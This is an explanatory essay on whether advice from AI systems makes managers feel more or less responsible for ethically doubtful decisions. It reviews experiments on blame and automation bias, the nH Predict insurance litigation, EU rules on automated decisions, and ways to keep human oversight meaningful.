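A manager can use advice as an excuse only if the adviser can share the blame, and it isn't obvious that software can. Suppose the recruiter's software finds social media posts showing that applicant B spent part of the career gap in treatment for depression, and recommends using the posts to estimate how long B would stay. The recruiter suspects this is wrong, but using the posts might save her from a costly hire.

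One hypothesis is that the system's recommendation gives the manager something to blame. If someone complains, she can point to the software, so she takes an ethical risk she would otherwise have avoided. Using an adviser to share the blame is called responsibility sharing. The opposite hypothesis is that software can't share the blame, because nobody can reprimand or fire it. The manager would then feel more exposed than if a colleague had advised her, and would take less risk.

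Because the manager has final authority, her formal responsibility is the same whether or not a system advised her. The hypotheses differ on how responsible she feels, how much blame she expects from others, and what she does as a result.

### A sales forecast with an adviser to blame

*Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023) tested responsibility sharing with 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. All had a budget and supervised at least one person. Each played the head of a business unit that makes walking aids and decided how many to produce the following year. An adviser, described as either a human marketing expert or an AI, recommended a number. The managers could adjust it, and they earned slightly more if production matched sales.

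The recommendation was deliberately poor. It came from a weighted average of the latest sales and the previous forecast, a method that lags behind when sales are growing. The managers could see how the adviser's forecasts had compared with sales over the past five years. If their own forecast was wrong by more than 10 per cent, the board would question their competence and demand a written justification.

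Some managers would not have to justify the adviser's number if they left it unchanged, however wrong it proved to be. The researchers called an adviser "blamable" under this rule. A smaller adjustment means a manager gave the advice more weight.

| Adviser | Could managers blame the adviser? | Managers | Average adjustment | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
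| Human | Yes | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers who could blame the human expert changed a forecast of 200,000 walking aids by about 5,500, while those who couldn't changed it by about 10,100. Being able to blame the AI had no such effect. A general aversion to algorithms doesn't explain the difference, because the managers considered the two advisers equally competent, trusted them about equally, and used their advice to the same extent when they could blame neither.

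Aschauer and colleagues think managers expect their superiors to accept blaming a human adviser more readily than blaming a machine. But the rule excused managers on the same terms whichever adviser they had, so an AI adviser would have protected them just as well. The managers may have been following habits from their own workplaces, where blaming the software could sound like a poor excuse.

Managers made more use of a blamable AI if they considered it socially competent. The researchers reason that a good scapegoat must be able to deal with criticism and explain itself to the boss. Managers who rated the blamable AI low on social competence adjusted its forecast by 6.85 per cent, while those who rated it high adjusted it by 4.48 per cent. For the blamable human, the adjustments were 2.39 per cent with a low rating and 3.00 per cent with a high one. However, the ratings came from questions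 about how comfortable people feel when dealing with robots, so they may reflect the managers more than the AI.

These differences are uncertain. The effect of being able to blame the adviser differed between the human and the AI at p = 0.059, and the role of social competence had a p-value of 0.071, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also excluded 82 of the original 225 managers for failing comprehension questions. The two groups with a blamable adviser ended up much smaller than the other two. If all four groups started at a similar size, the screening removed more people from those two and may have left different kinds of managers in them.

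Managers who could blame their adviser felt less responsible for the forecast than those who could not, whether the adviser was human (p = 0.001) or an AI (p = 0.010). So an AI can make managers feel less responsible, at least when their employer has announced that it will accept the AI as an excuse. But managers who could blame the AI relied on its forecast no more than the others did.

The study suggests that some managers will leave a poor recommendation alone to protect themselves. However, its task was not an ethical one, since a bad forecast harmed only the imaginary firm. Managers might act differently if the recommendation wronged an applicant, because guilt might then outweigh their wish to protect themselves.

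### A doubtful recommendation from an algorithm or from colleagues

Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński studied marketing managers making decisions with an obvious ethical side. They compared managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendations with managers who relied on a human team that used AI tools. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, those advised directly by the AI felt more responsible and were less willing to make ethically questionable decisions. Others also blamed them more heavily when the results were bad.

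Three further experiments by a Poznań team, with more than 400 managers, included a dilemma similar to the recruiter's about B's posts. Managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about candidates to make recruitment more effective, after a recommendation from either an algorithm or the human-resources department. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that managers took more responsibility for a possible breach of ethical norms when the algorithm had made the recommendation. In morally neutral cases, the source of the recommendation made no difference.

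The university gives no effect sizes for either set of experiments, so it isn't clear whether the algorithm made managers much more cautious or only slightly more so.

Another possible explanation is that managers expect human-resources staff to know employment and data-protection law. If those staff recommend using B's posts, the recruiter has some reason to think that it is allowed. An algorithm's recommendation gives her less reassurance, because it may only mean that the posts help to predict how long people stay. In the university's account, a hypothetical manager thinks that the specialists know better and that using the data must be justified. A manager who thinks this way has changed her mind about whether the act is wrong, rather than shifted the blame to her colleagues. This would also explain why the source mattered only when the recommendation was ethically doubtful.

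A study could test this by having both advisers say that the legal department had approved the use of the data. If managers still felt more responsible after the algorithm's recommendation, the difference would have to come from something other than legal reassurance.

The results of the Poznań marketing experiments and the forecasting experiment conflict less than they seem to, because in both, managers were more willing to share responsibility with humans than with a machine. But in the forecasting experiment, managers who could blame an AI behaved much like managers with nobody to blame, while marketing managers advised by a machine were more cautious than those advised by humans. The marketing experiments had no group without advice, so these managers' caution could also have been the ordinary caution of people who decide alone.

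### Who is responsible for a team's mistake?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides better figures on feelings of responsibility. Its four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, concerned a two-member team processing bank loans. One member was human, and the other was an AI for some participants and a human for the rest. In one scenario, the team turned out to have discriminated against applicants, but nothing showed which member was at fault.

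When participants imagined themselves on the team, they rated their own responsibility 7 to 10 points higher out of 100 with an AI teammate than with a human one. In the fourth study, the averages were 55.6 with an AI and 45.3 with a human. Participants who judged somebody else on the team also rated that person as more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 9 to 14 points. Those who imagined themselves on the team accepted more blame without any evidence that they had done something wrong, even though people often try to shift blame away from themselves.

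Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human, and this statistically accounted for the effect. An agent that can't do otherwise deserves less blame, so more blame falls on the teammate who could have questioned the result. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not account for the effect. Software that acts more independently might therefore become easier to blame, even if nobody thinks it is conscious.

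The effect was nearly as large when the mistake was only a filing error (11 points) as when the team had lent irresponsibly (14 points). That doesn't fit well with the Poznań finding that the source made no difference in morally neutral cases. But somebody still has to answer for a filing error, whereas a neutral recommendation may leave nothing to blame anyone for.

The loan studies measured judgments of responsibility after something had gone wrong. They don't show that people who expect to be held responsible take fewer ethical risks beforehand. The AI was also a teammate sharing the work, and an adviser that the recruiter is free to ignore could be harder to blame.

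Bocian and Dong (2024), however, found in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for those of others. This is compatible with the loan studies if people shift some blame to an AI but would have shifted more to a human. The results may also differ because a person who has knowingly done wrong needs an excuse more than one whose team made a mistake of unknown origin.

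### What if the manager would otherwise have had no advice?

Comparing advice from an algorithm with advice from colleagues doesn't show whether the algorithm's advice makes managers feel more or less responsible than they would without advice. Suppose managers rate their responsibility for a doubtful decision at 85 out of 100 when they decide alone, 75 when an algorithm recommended it, and 60 when colleagues did. An experiment that compared only the two kinds of advice would show that managers feel 15 points more responsible with the algorithm than with colleagues. That would be the right figure for a firm replacing its human-resources advisers with software. But a firm that gave the software to managers who used to decide alone would reduce their sense of responsibility by 10 points.

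*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on human oversight, comes closer to the missing comparison. In it, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a support system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with four, two or one. Participants who could choose from all six were in much the same position as people with no advice.

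In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash. Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible than the rest. The researchers found no significant difference among those with two, four and six, although with about 70 people per group they could have missed a small one. Participants with one action could still reject it, but did so only about 3 per cent of the time. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation, but they did not hold the developer more responsible.

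A system can therefore narrow a decision considerably without making people feel much less responsible, as long as it leaves them a real choice. Hiring software that recommends applicant A but still shows applicant B does not exactly match either version of the drone task. A recruiter who can still compare the two applicants may feel as responsible as she would without the software, but if she can only accept A or leave the vacancy open, she may feel that the software has made the decision. However, the participants were not managers, and the crash harmed nobody.

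### Does feeling responsible make managers refuse advice?

A manager's sense of responsibility can also affect whether she accepts the advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Managerial Decisions* (2022), a conference paper from the University of St. Gallen, reports two experiments on marketing decisions. Managers who felt more responsible were less likely to accept an algorithm's recommendation. Whether they accepted a human's recommendation did not depend on how responsible they felt.

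The managers who felt most responsible were the least keen to accept the algorithm's recommendation. If managers used algorithms mainly as scapegoats, these managers should have been the keenest, because they had the most to gain from sharing the responsibility. The second experiment suggests that they were reluctant because of a sense of ownership, the feeling that a decision is one's own. For example, a recruiter who takes pride in her appointments might reject the software's choice even if nobody would blame her for it.

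Managers who feel responsible don't necessarily make more ethical decisions. A recruiter who feels that the decision is hers might reject the system's advice to use B's private posts, but she might also dismiss its warning that her shortlist is discriminatory. The effect of her independence depends on whether the advice was better than her own judgement.

### Do other people punish the manager less?

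Even if the recruiter feels fully responsible, advice may protect her if other people blame her less. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* measured this with real money. Decision-makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to an environmental charity. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged their choices. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and every point spent took three from the decision-maker. The table shows the average number of points evaluators spent punishing people who had kept all 100.

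| What the advice encouraged | Advice from AI | Advice from a human |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping all the points | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Giving some to charity | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. Advice to be selfish reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether a human or GPT-4 had written it. Advice to be generous increased the punishment by about 13 per cent, presumably because these people had ignored a reminder of the better option.

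The protection was small in absolute terms. A selfish person lost an average of about 65p without advice and 52p after selfish advice. Keeping all the points earned £1.60 more than sharing them, so the selfish choice was still profitable either way, and the 13p difference would hardly have changed anyone's mind. But a manager accused of discrimination has far more to lose, and a one-fifth reduction in blame might matter to her.

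Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When people had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. This small difference is in the same direction as the results from Poznań, but it didn't lead to a difference in punishment. Evaluators may have been unwilling to pay to act on a distinction they made on the scale.

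The human advisers were also strangers paid to write a short text. A human-resources department has a professional duty to give sound advice, so the recruiter's boss could hold it to account in a way that would make no sense for an anonymous participant. Managers may find it easier to blame colleagues because of the colleagues' jobs, not simply because they are human.

Blaming software can be a poor defence when a professional had a clear duty to check its work. The same paper mentions American lawyers fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice.

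*When Humans Collaborate with AI* (Gill, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on medical triage, tax filing and student grading. People blamed the human more for a bad outcome, and gave the human more credit for a good one, if the human had overridden the AI rather than followed it. There was no evidence that humans made a scapegoat of the AI when things went badly, although they claimed more credit than they gave the AI when things went well.

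The recruiter, like a judge worried about a visible mistake, therefore has some reason to follow the software, even if it recommends using B's posts.

### An experiment that could decide

The existing experiments vary the adviser, the task and the chance of blame, but none includes both an ethical temptation and a comparison group with no adviser. Gaczek is now planning experiments in which professionals work with real language-model agents. The project's description, *Bridging the Responsibility Gap*, warns that AI can make managers feel less accountable, but he and Leszczyński found the opposite in their earlier experiments.

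In a decisive experiment, managers could earn a bonus for choosing the applicant who performs best on a paid task. The applicants would be volunteers, as in the European Commission's hiring experiment, and would have asked for one private answer to be ignored. Using that answer would improve a manager's chance of the bonus but could keep an applicant from getting the work.

One group of managers would read an unsigned note with the relevant facts and arguments. The others would read the same material with a recommendation to use the private answer, from either an AI or a colleague. A review panel would question everyone who used it and could take away the bonus. Half of the managers with each adviser would know that the panel accepted "I followed the recommendation" as an excuse, and half would know that it didn't. The hypotheses make different predictions about the AI:

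| Comparison | Software gives managers something to blame | Software leaves managers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation, excuse accepted or not | More use the private answer when the panel accepts the excuse | Little difference |
| AI recommendation or unsigned note | More use it after the recommendation | Fewer use it after the recommendation |
| Felt responsibility, compared with the note | Lower | Higher |

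The best test of responsibility sharing compares accepting the excuse with refusing it, because the advice is identical and only its value as an excuse changes. The comparison with the note is harder to interpret. If more managers used the private answer after the AI's recommendation than after the note, they might have found the recommendation persuasive. If fewer did, that would be strong evidence that they felt exposed, since persuasion would have led more of them to use it.

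The researchers should record the choice before asking about responsibility, so that the question doesn't remind managers of their duties. They would also need many more managers than the forecasting experiment had. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the use of the private answer, they would need about 290 people per group, or 1,450 across the five groups. Testing whether the effect of an excuse is 10 percentage points larger with a colleague than with an AI would take about twice as many people per group.

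## What would make the manager's final authority effective?

A manager can have the right to refuse advice without being able to exercise that right. Suppose the recruiter has three hours for 40 applications, each with a recommendation from the software. Accepting a recommendation takes her one minute, but checking one properly takes 20, because she may have to phone an applicant about a career gap. She has time to check seven. For the other 33, she can only trust the software or guess that it is wrong.

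The manager also needs information beyond what is on the screen, enough competence to recognise a bad recommendation, and an employer who won't penalise her for overriding it. Even an experienced recruiter with plenty of time can't correct the label "retention risk" if she can't find out what it is based on.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. He argued that the policies can even do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a system, that the system is suitable and the proposed oversight works, and then to submit its case to public review.

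Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023), in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" and said it is mostly the AI that decides. Their experiments don't support the second claim, because the advice about the friend and the stranger had a clear effect but left plenty of room for human judgement. Some professionals also correct a system when they have other information and can act on it, as the child-welfare staff and the Danish recruiters did. Green's demand for evidence about each system is therefore easier to defend than a general claim that oversight fails.

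### How can advice become binding without a rule?

A firm can tell its recruiters they are free to decide but still set a target for how many of their appointments should match the software's choice. It can give them so many vacancies that they have no time to disagree. Or it can ask for a written justification only when they depart from the advice, which makes agreeing the easier choice. This unequal burden isn't always wrong, and in Kentucky it served a goal the legislature had openly chosen.

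### The nH Predict case

A dispute over American health insurance shows how hard it can be to establish who is really deciding. The insurer UnitedHealth uses a program called nH Predict in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance scheme for older Americans. The program comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of six million others and estimates how long that patient will need in a nursing home.

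According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only physicians can deny coverage. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care, and they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians. The company maintains that the physicians don't rely on the nH Predict program when they deny coverage, but coordinators use it to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to stay.

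Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the program for the health news site STAT in 2023, in articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Internal documents showed that in 2022 naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted number of days. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so she could let one stay longer if others left early.

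The margin was still very small. One coordinator had 27 patients, and the program predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If the program predicted the same for all 27, their stays would total 459 days, and 1 per cent of that is less than five days. Giving one patient an extra week would put the coordinator over the limit unless another patient went home early. She could approve the extra week, but her own performance figures gave her a reason not to.

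One training document also put the burden of justification on nursing homes that considered it unsafe for a patient to leave. Coordinators were to respond that the prediction came from similar patients, and the document included the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth fired her for late paperwork and for missing goals, including the length-of-stay target. The company replied that the target was one of several measures, that missing it only prompted a closer look, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care.

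Some evidence also contradicts the company's account of its physicians. In 2019, the program predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth physician cited that figure in arguing that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". But Walter's insurer wasn't UnitedHealth, which didn't yet own naviHealth, and the physician may have had reasons other than the prediction.

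*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022. The rise coincided with naviHealth taking over this work, but that doesn't show that the nH Predict program caused it. The figures cover admissions, whereas the main dispute is about how long patients could stay, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the program didn't decide admissions.

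The same report contains more direct evidence about another UnitedHealthcare tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. In early tests, clinicians using it worked faster and denied more requests. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials were based on evidence that the original reviews had missed. If that is right, the tool improved the decisions, but either way it changed them while humans kept the power to deny.

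The "90 per cent error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from a lawsuit by patients and their families and refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). According to the complaint, about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. They probably have stronger cases than most, so the 90 per cent can't be applied to patients who don't appeal.

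The families sued in November 2023. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated and disciplined coordinators, how its AI review board oversaw nH Predict, and whether the program's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The order did not decide whether the program made coverage decisions. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and under its timetable the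 case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

Even if UnitedHealth wins the contract claim, the program could have influenced care. If a coordinator schedules a review for day 17 because the program predicted a 17-day stay, the patient has to justify staying longer at that point rather than a week later. A physician may then decide the case without seeing the prediction.

### What counts as human involvement in law?

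Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has applied since 2018, with exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

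Under guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, firms cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having somebody approve each result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score, and SCHUFA disclosed only the general method. It argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the bank doesn't know how the score works and the agency would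 have no duty to say.

The judgment set no percentage for "drawing strongly" on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. That finding shows how often the banks' decisions agreed with the score, but the banks might have refused many of the same people without it. To show that its managers don't draw strongly on a score, a firm would need better evidence than their freedom to ignore it, such as a comparison with decisions made without the score.

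In hiring, the judgment means that a vendor's score could count as the decision even though the recruiter sends the rejection letter. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less clear whether the judgment applies to software that a firm builds for itself. For such software, the test would more likely be whether the recruiter was meaningfully involved.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

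These duties cover competence and information fairly well. Neither article mentions workload or performance targets, although "support" could include enough time. Being aware of automation bias also protects only weakly against it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had read that a system might lead them to discriminate followed its advice as often as others followed a fair system's.

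The rules don't yet apply to hiring software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for systems used in employment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

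An organisation could ask the recruiter to record her own choice before she sees the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways to make people think first: delaying the advice and showing it only when people pressed a button. The 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals. As a group, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate it. People also liked the most effective designs least, which could tempt a firm to drop them.

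Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays in *Who Goes First?*. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Deciding first may therefore make people more attached to their own answer without making them better at spotting the AI's mistakes. This attachment has limits, because advice still influenced people who had already decided in Wolff's fourth study.

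A system could instead show considerations and leave out the verdict. Poszler and Lange's case for this is mostly theoretical, but *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) provides some experimental support, again using choices about food. People who saw an explanation, with or without a recommendation, made better decisions than people without help, but only those who saw no recommendation also learned something about nutrition. For the recruiter, the equivalent would be "B has nine years' experience and an unexplained gap of 18 months". Somebody still has to choose which facts appear, so such a system can steer her too.

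A second adviser could argue for the other applicant. When the advisers in Wolff's third study disagreed, neither had a consistent advantage, which suggests that opposed advice largely cancels out. That protects the recruiter from bad advice but also deprives her of the benefit of good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that people who always saw a second opinion relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Letting them decide when to ask for a second opinion sometimes prevented the drop in reliance on correct advice.

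If managers had to give reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it, disagreeing would no longer carry an extra burden. The closest evidence comes from flight simulations. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that participants made fewer errors of automation bias when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They had to account for how well they did whether or not they followed the machine, so the experiment only indirectly supports requiring reasons for both choices. A recruiter could also meet the requirement by pasting in the software's explanation. If she had to give one relevant fact that wasn't in the recommendation, it would be harder to comply without looking at the file.

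*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), another simulation study by Skitka's team, found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction but didn't help them notice problems that the system had failed to report. Pairs of people did no better than individuals, so adding a second reviewer who looks at the same screen may achieve little. Telling managers that the advice comes from a machine may also achieve little, since it had little effect in the experiments on disclosure.

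Most of these tests involved food, X-rays or aircraft, where participants had no reason to want the wrong answer, but a manager may welcome the system's mistake. Ostermaier and colleagues describe a game in which a player asked for some of another player's money and an algorithm also named an amount. The player could take only the smaller of the two amounts, and so could correct a greedy algorithm by asking for less. Players who knew that the algorithm wouldn't restrain them asked for more. If the software wrongly rejects an applicant whom the recruiter finds inconvenient, asking her to think first won't necessarily make her object, so someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the decision would have to review the case.

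### Could more overrides make decisions worse?

If the software is usually right, most opportunities to override it are opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose it gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a new procedure makes recruiters more willing to disagree:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (out of 100) | 30 | 60 |
| Right recommendations overridden (out of 900) | 45 | 135 |
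| Wrong final decisions | 115 | 175 |

The recruiters now catch twice as many of the software's errors, but they make 60 more wrong decisions overall. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, overriding an extra 1% of the right recommendations cancels out the benefit of overriding an extra 9% of the wrong ones. In practice, too, most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the risk tool they could overrule.

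An organisation should aim for more selective overrides, which may well mean fewer of them. The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the tool lacked, so a recruiter should have more freedom to depart from the software when she has learned something new about an applicant than when she has only a hunch.

The table also assumes that everyone agrees on what makes a recommendation right. If "right" means that the software correctly predicted who would stay longest, a recruiter who appoints B because it is unfair to penalise caring for a parent has made an error by that standard, even though she was rejecting the standard itself. Repeating that argument in every case is inefficient. She needs a way to challenge the retention rule, and the firm needs someone with the power to change it.

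The objection still holds for some narrow predictions. If tests show that overrides mostly do damage and nobody disputes the goal, the firm could reasonably limit overrides. It should then stop presenting the manager's final say as the safeguard.

### What could an organisation measure?

The easiest measure is how often managers override the advice in each type of case. An overall rate of 5 per cent could combine 8 per cent for most applicants with almost none for those with career gaps. A low rate can mean either that the advice is good or that managers don't check it, so the firm can use it only to decide which cases to examine. The firm should also record how long each decision took and whether the manager opened the file. This is a form of surveillance, and it does harm if the firm uses the records to rank managers. If the firm set a target of "at least 5 per cent overrides", managers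 would override advice just to meet it, as they would accept advice just to meet a target for agreement.

A firm could measure the advice's influence by withholding it in randomly chosen cases. Suppose it hides the software's recommendation for one applicant in ten. If recruiters interview 50 per cent of recommended applicants when they see the recommendation and 40 per cent when they don't, the advice raises the interview rate by 10 percentage points. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent power would take about 2,100 recommended applicants, 210 of them with the advice hidden, and more if each recruiter's decisions resemble one another.

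The Wisconsin trial withheld the advice in some real bail cases, so withholding it is possible even when the stakes are high. This is hardest to justify where people already know that the advice prevents serious harm, such as a warning about a dangerous drug combination. In those cases, a firm can delay the advice instead. The manager records a provisional decision, sees the recommendation and then makes the final decision, so nobody goes without the warning. This method is less informative because giving a first answer can change how the manager responds to the advice.

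An organization can test whether managers catch errors by planting wrong advice. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and tell the screener afterwards. A hiring firm could add invented applicants with recommendations that break its written policy or rely on a plainly false date. The errors should be clear so that nobody has to argue over which applicant was ethically preferable.

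Planting wrong advice about a real applicant would be unacceptable unless somebody were certain to intercept the decision before it took effect, and even then the applicant might lose time. Invented applicants and closed cases are safer, provided that no invented applicant takes a real one's interview slot. Managers should know in advance that the firm runs such tests. That may make them more careful than usual, so the tests would measure how well they perform when alert. The results are also too imprecise to reveal much about individuals. A manager who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. The firm should pool the results across managers and, if many errors get through, first examine the managers' caseloads and the information on their screens.
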